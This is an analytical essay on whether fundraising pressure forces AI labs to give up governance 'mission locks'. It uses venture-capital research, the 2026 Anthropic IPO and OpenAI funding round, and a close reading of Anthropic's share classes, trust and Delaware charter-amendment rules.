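If R = 1,250, p = 0.8, d = 0.2 and B = 200, the project's expected value is 0.8 × 1,250 = 1,000. The insiders must keep 1,000 of the 1,250, which leaves 250 for investors if the project succeeds. Pledgeable income is 0.8 × 250 = 200, or 20% of the expected value.

Suppose the mission lock lowers R to 1,125 and the expected value to 900. The insiders still have to keep 1,000, so pledgeable income falls to 0.8 × 125 = 100. In the table, keeping the lock reduced the most the lab could raise only from 200 to 180. When insiders need a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the whole cost of the lock comes out of the investors' share, and the lab has to drop the lock to raise any sum between 100 and 200.

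At an AI lab, the worry is more that researchers will leave for a competitor than that they will be idle. But the effect is similar, because the lab has to let them keep shares worth enough to match outside offers.

### What moves each number

The amount the lab has to raise depends on how much of its funding gap it can't cover from savings or loans. This can be less than the amount it wants to raise. A lab that wants 190 could raise 180, keep its lock and do without the last 10, unless its compute contracts already commit it to spending the full amount.

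The size of a round matters mainly relative to the lab's value. If V, L and I all double, the percentages in the table stay the same. With a 20% limit and a lock that costs a tenth of the lab's value, the lab is safe as long as it raises no more than 18% of what it will be worth after the round. The second premise, that a lab needs larger and larger sums, therefore leads to concessions only if those sums grow faster than the lab's value.

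Growth helps even more if founders and staff need a fixed amount. Suppose the lab's value doubles to 2,000 without the lock and 1,800 with it, while they still need shares worth 800. Investors can then hold shares worth up to 1,000 with the lock in place, compared with 100 before. Rising wages for researchers would use up part of this gain.

The cost of the lock depends on what investors expect its holders to do. It rises if the holders show that they will use their power in ways that hurt the company, and it falls if customers or staff trust the lab more because of the lock. Investors could even pay extra to keep the lock in place. The cost can also vary widely between investors, which an average would not show. Some funds may refuse to buy unusual shares at any price, and a discount won't help a lab that can't fill a round without them.

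The price of founder control at ordinary start-ups offers a rough comparison. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science companies from 2005 to 2012. He gave a company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Some companies answered more than once, so he could track them over time, which removes fixed differences in quality between start-ups.

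Wasserman reports that each additional point of founder control went with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. He measured valuations in logarithms, so his coefficients of −0.158 and −0.199 actually imply valuations 14.6% and 18.0% lower. A 10% cost for a mission lock therefore doesn't look far-fetched. But a founder can reduce a company's value by running it badly, which has nothing to do with a mission. Causation may also run the other way, if companies that become valuable find it easier to hire a professional chief executive.

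Another of Wasserman's results fits poorly with an argument about the cost of compute. He expected founder control to reduce value more in industries that need a lot of capital, such as drug development and semiconductors, than in software, but he found no significant difference. Founders in the capital-intensive industries had less control, by only 0.07 points on his scale from 0 to 2. The typical company in the survey had raised $7 million, though, so these results are weak evidence about a lab that raises billions.

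### Why concessions can accumulate

Concessions form a ratchet only if they aren't later reversed. Suppose the lab drops its lock to raise 190, and two years later it has money to spare. Restoring the lock would reduce the company's value by 100, so the investors, who own 19%, would lose 19. If the controllers still value the lock at 500, they should be able to compensate the investors and restore it. The fourth premise needs a reason why this doesn't happen.

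Investors' vetoes are one reason. Kaplan and Stromberg found that shareholders sometimes vote on large acquisitions, asset sales and later funding rounds. An investor that can veto a charter amendment can hold out for much more than 19, since it knows what the lock is worth to the controllers. After several rounds, the lab may have to satisfy several groups of investors, any of which can block the deal.

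Staged funding brings the next negotiation closer. Investors may promise a large sum but release some of it only when the company meets a target, or they may invest a smaller sum that runs out sooner. Either way, they can withhold further money if they are dissatisfied. The target can concern governance as well as performance, as when investors made part of OpenAI's funding conditional on its restructuring.

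Kaplan and Stromberg examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. When investors held back part of a first round, they released about half of the money at the start, on average. They were certain to hold a majority of the votes in 65% of these rounds, compared with 28% of first rounds paid all at once. Investors may have wanted both protections at riskier companies, so holding back money didn't necessarily cause the difference. But the difference suggests that investors don't treat the threat of withholding money as a substitute for votes.

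Staging can also help a lab keep its lock. Suppose the lab raises 190 in two rounds of 95. It sells 10.6% in the first round with the lock in place. If it is worth 1,350 after the second round, it sells another 7.0%, and the investors from both rounds hold about 17% after dilution, below the limit of 20%. But if it is worth only 850, they would hold 20.6%. Dropping the lock would raise the value to about 944 and reduce their combined stake to 19.6%. A lab that stages its funding is betting that its value will grow, and in this example a fall of less than 6% between rounds would push the investors' stake over the limit if the lab kept the lock.

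Earlier terms also become the starting point for later ones. A new investor will usually ask for at least what the last one got, and the lab's lawyers will find it hard to justify offering less. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, about 30% of later rounds reopened terms from an earlier one. The most common change was to the share price at which investors would have to give up their special rights. It usually raised that price, so investors kept the rights for longer. Some changes favored the company, such as waiving a target it had missed.

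The lab's staff may not want the lock back either. When the lab in the example raised 100, dropping the lock would have made the earlier shareholders 100 richer, so employees who owned 30% of those shares would have gained 30. The more a lab pays its staff in shares, the more of them lose money when it protects its mission. Their pressure against the lock is likely to be strongest when they are about to sell.

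These mechanisms fit how control moves in ordinary start-ups. The table shows Kaplan and Stromberg's figures by funding round. The investor columns count only companies where investors had a majority whatever happened, and the last column assumes that founders met all their targets.

| Round | Investors hold most votes | Investors hold most board seats | Founders' average stake |
|---|---|---|---|
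| First | 41% | 12% | 40% |
| Second | 61% | 27% | 26% |
| Third | 61% | 35% | 24% |
| Fourth or later | 71% | 55% | 22% |

Founders were certain of a voting majority in 21% of first rounds and in none of the fourth or later rounds. The later rounds don't include all the same companies, because some had failed, gone public or been sold by then. But the pattern also appears within companies. Across 90 pairs of consecutive rounds, the share of companies in which investors were certain of a voting majority rose by 19 percentage points.

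Most of investors' gain in control may be plain dilution rather than a ratchet. In every round, their share of the votes was between 1.1 and 1.2 times their share of the profits, and the ratio didn't rise on average from one round to the next. Investors gained voting control because they bought more of the company, not because each share carried more votes. Dilution wouldn't weaken a mission lock that doesn't depend on the number of shares. The parties negotiate board seats separately from shares. Investors gained seats, but their share of the seats fell relative to their share of the profits from one round to the next.

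### What undoes them

Venture contracts often end investors' special rights if the company goes public successfully enough. Investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights such as vetoes and first claim on the money if someone buys or liquidates the company. In 95% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, these shares would automatically become common shares, and lose those rights, if the company made a sufficiently successful initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The median required IPO price was three times what the investor had paid, which is a return of about 31% a year over four years.

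Other contracts tied control to the company's results before any IPO. In one deal, the founder could veto a sale of the company for three years as long as revenue and profit reached at least 80% of the plan. In another, investors could use all their votes only if earnings fell below a set level. A mission lock could in principle work the same way, with investors' powers lapsing once the lab could pay its own bills.

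A company can also buy investors out, but it needs their agreement unless the contract says otherwise. In 79% of the rounds Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the contract let investors demand their money back, typically after five years, but gave the company no right to make them take it. About a third of these contracts gave investors control of the board or the right to sell the business if the company couldn't pay.

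Conditions in the wider market can also reverse the direction of bargaining. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes research on companies that list with two classes of shares, as Facebook did. The researchers traced the rise of founder control to changes in the availability of financing over time. When money was easier to get, more founders still had control when their companies went public. A strictly one-way process would not produce this pattern across generations of companies, although it could still operate within each company.

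Broughman and Fried (2020), in *Do Founders Control Start-up Firms that Go Public?*, found that founders rarely regain control when investors lose it. (This is the same Jesse Fried who expects OpenAI might ask to modify its settlement.) They were testing a well-known theory that founders accept venture capital partly because an IPO will give them their company back.

Broughman and Fried studied about 18,000 start-ups that, according to their summary, received their first venture capital between 1990 and 2012. Of the companies that reached an IPO, 60% no longer had a founder as chief executive. Only half of the remaining founders kept the job for another three years, and they generally had little voting power. When a start-up first took venture capital, its founder had a 0.4% chance of eventually having real control of a public company for three years.

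That last figure is so low partly because most start-ups never list. The figures for companies that did list are more relevant to the capital ratchet. They show that investors' special rights can end on schedule under a contract without power returning to the people who had it first. By then, other shareholders hold most of the votes and the board has often replaced the founder.

A founder who loses control of one company can bargain for more control of the next, as Wasserman's account of Lew Cirne shows. Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave up three of its five board seats over two large funding rounds. The board replaced him as chief executive before the next round. Wily sold for $375 million in 2006, a result Cirne admits he could not have achieved himself. When he started his next company, New Relic, he had the money and reputation to bargain differently.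 He funded it himself for as long as he could and made sure he controlled its board. Wasserman found that experienced founders kept more control, as did Kaplan and Stromberg.

### How far this carries over to labs with a trust or a nonprofit

Control held by a trust or a nonprofit is in some ways harder to bargain away than a founder's. A founder who insists on control accepts a lower share price. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing, because other people bear the full 100 that the lock costs in the example, so they have no personal reason to give up the lock for a better price. A nonprofit's directors also can't treat its control as their own property, and a state attorney general may object if they give it up for too little.

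But trustees have no money with which to compensate investors, so they are in a weaker position than Aghion and Bolton's entrepreneur, who owns part of the business and can offer a larger share of the profits. The trustees depend on the founders and staff to accept the dilution needed to keep the lock. If the founders and staff refuse, the trustees have to choose between their powers and the funding, even when the lab as a whole could have afforded both.

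Trustees are also poorly placed to regain powers they have given up. A founder who loses a board seat can ask for it back when the company next needs him. A trust that has lost its veto may have no formal part in the next negotiation, and a trust that has dissolved has none. Restoring the lock then depends on executives or directors who could have more freedom without it. This may be the best reason to think that a mission lock, once weakened, would not recover. The studies of start-ups don't provide a test of it because they cover founders and investors, not trusts.

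At an ordinary start-up, an IPO converts preferred shares to common stock, which strips investors of their special rights and leaves power with whoever holds the most votes. A mission lock in the charter can survive that conversion, so a lab could have fewer investor vetoes after listing than before. Charters can also change in the lock's favor, as Anthropic's did when it removed an investor veto. But an IPO will not restore a lock that the lab has already dropped, and it brings in public shareholders who never agreed to the original bargain.

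The start-ups in these studies also sold much larger stakes than the 20% in the example. Venture investors held about 47% of the rights to profits after the average round in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, and the median round raised $4.5 million. Many of the companies had no revenue, which made investors almost 30% more likely to have voting control. A lab with billions in revenue can raise much more for each percentage point it sells, but its bills are also much larger.

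For a particular lab, it is useful to compare the size of a round with the value of the company. A lab that raises half its value to pay suppliers may have no way to keep its mission lock. If a lab sells only a few percent and concedes anyway, a shortage of pledgeable income is a poor explanation, unless the investors it needs would not buy at any price with the lock in place. The decision-makers more likely valued the lock less than the money they would have given up to keep it.

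## When investors compete for a place in the round

Investors differ in how much they dislike a mission lock, and a lab that many of them want to fund can sell its shares to those who dislike it least. If these investors have enough money, the lab can raise a very large sum without giving up any control. This objection to the capital ratchet requires only that the lab can replace any investor who makes demands.

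### What it costs to turn an investor away

In the example, the lab wants to raise 100 and is worth 900 with its lock. One investor accepts that valuation but then insists that the lab also drop the lock. A second investor would invest at a valuation of 890 without conditions. If the lab chooses the second investor, it must sell 11.24% of its shares instead of 11.11%, which costs the earlier shareholders about 1. The first investor therefore has almost no leverage, because the lab loses so little by refusing.

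If the next-best offer valued the lab at only 600, the lab would have to sell 16.7%, and refusing would cost the earlier shareholders 50. In general, if I is the amount raised, v₁ the first investor's valuation and v₂ the next one's, then

cost of refusing = I(v₁/v₂ − 1).

The more investors want to take part, the closer v₂ is likely to be to v₁.

Competition among investors helps a lab less when it needs a large sum. Suppose that five investors have 50 each and would accept the lock at valuations of 950, 940, 900, 850 and 700. Everyone in a round usually pays the same price, so the lab has to accept the lowest valuation among the investors it needs, which is 950 if it raises 50 but 700 if it raises 250.

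| Amount raised | Valuation | Stake sold | Offers left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 940 | 10.6% | 150 |
| 150 | 900 | 16.7% | 100 |
| 200 | 850 | 23.5% | 50 |
| 250 | 700 | 35.7% | 0 |

A lab that raises 100 can lose any of the five investors with little effect. If it raises 200, it can replace one who leaves only with the investor who values it at 700, which increases the stake it has to sell to 28.6%. If it raises 250, it needs all five, so any one of them can refuse to invest unless the lab drops its mission lock. Spare investors also don't help if they would make the same demand.

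OpenAI was in a weak position of this kind in March 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to supply $30 billion of a $40 billion round. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* reports that SoftBank would reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. The other investors' contribution would stay at $10 billion, a third of what SoftBank had agreed to supply, so they could not easily have made up the difference.

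### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 is the best evidence for the investor-competition objection. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The IPO instead sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. The seven founders sold about 24 million of those shares, and the company sold the rest. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 15% more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, the largest IPO in history.

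The buyers received limited votes, which can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board.

Hughes, in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*, reports that institutions ordered well over $500 billion of Anthropic's shares and individuals ordered another $115 billion to $120 billion. That is about seven times what was on sale. About 1,200 institutions placed orders, and more than half of them got nothing.

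No single buyer mattered much to a sale like this. The asset manager BlackRock asked for roughly $10 billion of shares and got about half, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. If BlackRock had withdrawn its order, total orders would have fallen by less than 2%.

Orders exaggerate demand, because an investor who expects to get half of what it asks for has a reason to ask for double. But even if investors wanted only a third of what they ordered, Anthropic could have sold twice as many shares as it offered.

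Anthropic could also choose its shareholders. Most of the stock went to sovereign wealth funds and "long-only" investors, who buy shares to hold them and don't bet on prices falling. Venture capital firms got very little. Some investors who were left out suspected that Anthropic had favored large users of Claude, though this was speculation.

Anthropic's IPO took place in a poor market. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes. Investors had earlier expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion, but in early November some were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and other shares not yet issued.

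Anthropic did not reduce the founders' control to attract buyers as the market fell. A September draft of its filing gave them 50.1% of the general vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and they had the same share when the company listed. Anthropic had created this arrangement ahead of the IPO, so the founders' formal control grew just before the company's largest share sale, which the capital ratchet argument would not predict.

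The sale also casts doubt on the OpenAI board's claim in December 2024 that investors at the scale it needed required conventional equity and a less unusual structure. Two years later, investors ordered more than $600 billion of shares in Anthropic, which has five classes of stock and a trust that elects most of its directors. But OpenAI's structure in 2024 also capped investors' profits, and Anthropic's new shareholders have no such cap. Investors may care much more about limits on their financial returns than about limits on their control.

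### What the sale leaves open

Investors have little room to negotiate in an IPO. The company publishes its charter, and they either buy at the offered price or stay away. Anthropic's sale shows there was plenty of demand for its shares despite its mission lock, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if Anthropic had to bargain with one investor who could supply most of the money.

The sale was also small relative to the company. The $119.5 billion that Anthropic and its founders raised, including a private sale of shares alongside the IPO, was about 8% of the $1.5 trillion valuation. In the earlier example, a lab whose lock cost a tenth of its value could raise up to 18% and still keep the lock. Unless its own limit was far lower, Anthropic could have raised much more before a shortage of pledgeable income forced it to choose between the money and the lock.

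Investors may still have paid less because of the lock. Axios had expected some to, and Anthropic warned in the draft filing that its structure could reduce the value of its ordinary shares. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company with an ordinary board. A discount would fit the objection, because Anthropic would have accepted a lower price to keep its protections.

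The private sale is harder to interpret. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from the chip manufacturer TSMC.

On its face, this suggests that the buyers put no value on votes, perhaps because the ordinary shares couldn't outvote the founders anyway. But several of these companies sell Anthropic chips and computing capacity, so they can benefit from its spending as well as its share price. An investor with no such business might have wanted a discount for giving up its vote. According to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, Google's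 purchase also fulfilled part of an earlier commitment, so some of the money was not new.

The banks that sold the shares had to accept unusual terms too. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that Anthropic told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the deal, and paid them nothing for selling the additional 15% of shares. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said Anthropic and SpaceX had enough market power to do this. He doubted that most other companies could, except possibly OpenAI. Anthropic's strong position may therefore be poor evidence about labs that investors want less.

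### The share price after the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the $83 offer price, and closed at $97.17. They fell another 8.5% the next day. On 24 November they dropped as low as $79.42, 4% below the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. By December they had recovered to 45% above the offer price, or about $120, Hindustan Times reported.

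Anthropic's charter was the same throughout. The price moved so much in a few weeks that it can't be used to tell whether investors were discounting the shares by 5% or 10% for the mission lock. The explanations investors and bankers gave for the early fall had more to do with the sale itself. Some blamed the opening price, which may have been too high. Others pointed to a provision that let current and former employees sell about 300 million shares immediately, whereas most companies make their staff wait several months.

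The fall also gave the new shareholders no way to pressure the company. Anthropic had already received all their money, so they had no later payment to withhold, and an unhappy shareholder could only sell to someone else.

A low price would matter more if Anthropic had to sell shares again, because it would need to sell more of them to raise the same amount. Early losses don't reliably predict whether that will happen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points out that Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012.

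### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI was raising money privately during the same weeks, and investors were much less eager. The table shows the round's progress as reported in Rai (2026), *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports* and NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
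|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
| 23 October | $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |

CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that two investors put the original valuation target even higher, at $1.5 trillion. The $11 billion was the first part of the round. A person familiar with the deal expected the rest within weeks, bringing the total to as much as $20 billion, so it would be misleading to compare the $11 billion alone with the $30 billion OpenAI had sought.

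OpenAI therefore accepted a lower price and less money. The press reports describe no change to the OpenAI Foundation's powers or to any other control right. The one new commercial term they mention favored OpenAI, because a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates would give it an option to lease new computing capacity there. The terms of private rounds are confidential, so a control term could have changed without anyone reporting it. On the public evidence, OpenAI conceded on price rather than control, as a lab that wants to keep its governance arrangements should.

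This was a mild test because even $30 billion would have been less than 3% of OpenAI, while the $122 billion it raised in March was about 14% of its valuation at the time. OpenAI also had enough savings to manage without the last $10 billion or $20 billion. The price was lower than it had hoped, but still almost 50% above the March valuation of $852 billion.

Competition among investors had limits in this round. OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money from many of the same people. Some were tired of investing large sums in AI companies, and some wanted to see how Anthropic priced its shares before committing to OpenAI. OpenAI had set a deadline of 30 October partly to get ahead of Anthropic's listing. When two labs need very large sums at once, they have to compete for investors, and an investor who turns one down may fund the other.

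Sam Altman said in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That was true of Anthropic's shares, but his own company had just cut the size and price of its round. Strong demand for AI companies as a group is not enough to protect a particular lab.

### Plentiful capital and founders' control

Research on ordinary start-ups supports the idea that plentiful money shifts power towards founders. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, studied a 1996 American law that made it easier for private companies to raise money across state lines and for private investment funds to grow. They conclude that the law increased the supply of capital to older start-ups. In their account, founders used the resulting bargaining power to keep their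 companies private for longer.

A founder who can raise money privately doesn't have to accept a listing on bad terms or at a bad time. OpenAI has used this freedom. In September 2026 Altman ruled out an IPO that year because of concerns about AI safety, and he told Fortune that "we don't feel pressure on that" (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A company that needed public investors' money to make its next payment to suppliers could not have waited so calmly.

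Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022), whose dual-class research was mentioned earlier, studied founders who did go public. They found that the gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the profits was widest where founders had the most bargaining power. They attribute the growth of this gap to more plentiful private capital and to new technology that reduced the amount of outside money companies needed.

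The second change, cheaper technology, is a reason for caution about AI labs. It helped many software founders keep control because they could build a product with little money. A frontier lab has plenty of capital available, but it also needs far more than those companies did. Both the supply of capital and the need for it favored founders in the study, but at a lab the supply helps founders keep control while the need makes control harder to keep.

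Both studies are also hard to apply to a mission lock because they concern founders, who bargain for themselves. Competition among investors stops them from taking a lock away and lets the people negotiating for the lab get more of what they want, but those people may not want a strong trust or nonprofit. Founders who cared little about the mission could use a strong position to weaken their trust and keep the power themselves.

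### Whether good terms survive a bad market

One reply to the objection about investor competition is that terms won in a rising market prove little, because they haven't been tested. Investors who expect large returns may not care about votes. They are more likely to care when the lab is losing money and they disagree with its directors about how to stop the losses. If the lab then needs new funding, they may ask for the control they previously went without.

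Investors' mood can change quickly. One of OpenAI's backers, for example, said the company's fundraising began amid enthusiasm for AI and then ran into a sharp reversal in the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*.

A control right in a charter doesn't expire when the market falls. Investors and the company agree on a new price each time it sells shares, but the charter stays the same until the people with the power to amend it do so. An investor who bought shares with limited votes when the market was strong therefore still has limited votes after it weakens. This persistence makes concessions hard to reverse, but it also protects a lab that has conceded nothing.

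Anthropic wrote some of its terms to last a very long time. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors, each serving for three years. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement in favor of electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

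But a new investor can refuse to invest until the lab's controllers amend the charter, and the controllers might agree if the alternative were to default on a compute contract.

In a good market, a lab can also raise more than it needs and save the rest, as Anthropic has done, to avoid having to raise money in a bad one. If Anthropic's savings last until investors are enthusiastic again, its temporary bargaining power will have given it lasting independence.

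A slump in AI could leave a lab short of money when it is hardest to raise, because the lab's revenue, its share price and the wealth of its likely investors could all fall together. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said of Anthropic, OpenAI and the companies around them that "if one falls, they drag the others down with them." Chip and cloud companies that had bought shares during the boom might have less to spend, and a rival lab might be asking them for money too.

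If Anthropic needed another $120 billion when it was worth $300 billion, it would have to sell 40% of its shares, compared with about 8% in November 2026. Few investors could take a large part in such a round, so Anthropic would struggle to replace any who wanted the mission lock removed.

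## Voting rights that new shares do not dilute

Even if Anthropic had to sell 40% of its shares in a bad year, the buyers could not outvote its founders or choose most of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation's power over its company's board doesn't depend on the number of shares either. The capital ratchet could weaken these rights only through the rules for amending them or through the bodies that hold them.

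### How a charter fixes a vote

A charter can let only one class of shares elect certain directors. Holders of other classes cannot vote on those seats, however many shares they own.

A trust with the right to elect a fixed number of directors can lose its majority if the board grows. If it elects four of seven directors and the company enlarges the board to nine, it keeps its four seats but no longer has a majority. A right to elect a majority of the authorized seats would give it five. Anthropic describes its trust's right in this safer form.

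A charter can also tie the votes of one class to the votes of another, as Anthropic's does for the single Class F share that belongs to its founders' company, Founder LLC. Let A be the total votes of the ordinary Class A shares and F the votes of the founders' share. F must be 50.1% of the total, so F/(A + F) = 0.501, which gives

F = A × 0.501/0.499.

With 13 billion Class A shares, the founders' share has about 13.05 billion votes. If the company issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share has about 14.06 billion votes. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the founders had a fixed 13.05 billion votes instead.

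| Class A votes (billions) | Class F votes (billions) | Founder LLC's share | Share with a fixed block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.05 | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 14 | 14.06 | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 26 | 26.10 | 50.1% | 33.4% |

The fixed block would lose its majority after the company issued about 52 million new shares, roughly a twentieth of the number sold in Anthropic's IPO. Under the formula, new Class A shares dilute only other Class A shareholders, who divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so an investor with a tenth of the Class A shares has 4.99%.

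The founders also own Class A shares, and the holdings that Financial Express lists for the end of September 2026 add up to about 1.7 billion, including some stock options. If there are 13 billion Class A shares, the founders hold 13% of them, which brings their combined vote to almost 57%. They can win any vote that needs a simple majority. For a two-thirds vote, they would need the support of about another fifth of the Class A shares.

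### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but generally has no other vote | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
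| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N holders include Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When a holder sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, each share generally becomes a Class A share and gains a vote. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company. If the fund sold them all to unaffiliated buyers, the buyers would have about 847 million new votes and Founder LLC would automatically gain about 850 million.

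Anthropic and OpenAI both use the name "Class N" for shares, but the voting rights differ. Anthropic's Class N shares carry no general vote, while OpenAI's belong to the OpenAI Foundation and let it appoint the board of the for-profit company.

### What the trust and the founders can each do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than PBC status because a PBC's directors are directly accountable only to shareholders. The trust is supposed to fill that gap by choosing most of the directors.

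The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Mowshowitz thinks these four look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters if the trust's job is to recognize a dangerous model.

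Trustees don't run the company or vote on its products. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace those directors with others willing to do it, which would give everyone else time to object.

The trust also has a board majority only when it has filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force in early October 2026, before the IPO. The board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected one director, and the trust elected four. But one of the trust's seats was vacant after a resignation in May, so its appointees made up only half of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie unless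 he had a conflict of interest.

The trust's choice may be limited further. Reports before the listing indicated that the seventh director would need the consent of a committee that the founders were expected to control. If this requirement applies to one of the trust's four seats, the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats by itself, which is not a majority. The founders couldn't fill the seat alone either, but they could keep it empty by refusing consent. If the old tie-break rule also survived the IPO, an empty seat would favor Dario Amodei in most disputes, though presumably not in a vote on his own dismissal.

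Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee, which normally vets board candidates. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The exemption has therefore given an executive more say over who joins the board.

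Founder LLC has seven members with one vote each. Any four can decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The members are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, Founder LLC must vote its share in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose that three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A shareholders vote 60 to 40 in favor. The Class F votes are then also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

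### What Delaware law requires for a change

Delaware law governs both companies. Under section 242 of the state's General Corporation Law, the board generally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it too. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also agree, even if the class normally has no vote. A charter can require larger majorities, and shareholders then need the same larger majority to remove that requirement.

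To take away the trust's right to elect directors by amending the charter, someone would therefore need the approval of:

- the board, where the trust elects most of the directors;
- the shareholders as a whole, where the founders have 50.1% of the votes;
- the only holder of Class T stock, which is the trust.

Public shareholders can't give any of these approvals by themselves, and the trust alone can block the amendment. The founders' Class F rights have similar protection because Founder LLC holds a majority of the general vote and is the only member of its class.

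The charter that loops examined was even stricter about converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares, which required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.

A merger can get around these protections. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on harmful amendments doesn't automatically cover a merger with the same effect, so lawyers who want to close the gap write mergers into the class's veto. The board still has to approve a merger, which gives the trust's directors a chance to stop it. UA.News reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult.

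PBC status is easier to remove. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. If Anthropic's charter doesn't, the founders could approve the change without other shareholders' votes, though the directors would have to propose it first. The trust would still elect most of the board afterwards, but those directors would no longer have a statutory duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

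### Who can end the trust

The charter protects the trust's share, but a separate trust agreement governs the trust. Someone who can amend that agreement may be able to replace the trustees, or tell them what to do with the share, without amending the charter.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement under its original design. The trustees and stockholders could amend it together, the trustees and directors could amend it together until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, or a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The third method was intended as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their power, and the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

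The second method should have expired by now. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier charter, quotes a definition under which the trust's phase-in would end in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By October 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

The stockholder override is the serious threat. Reports before the IPO put the threshold at 85% of shareholder votes. Loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. The charter also referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that included the trust. Loops said this agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way, but had no evidence that it does.

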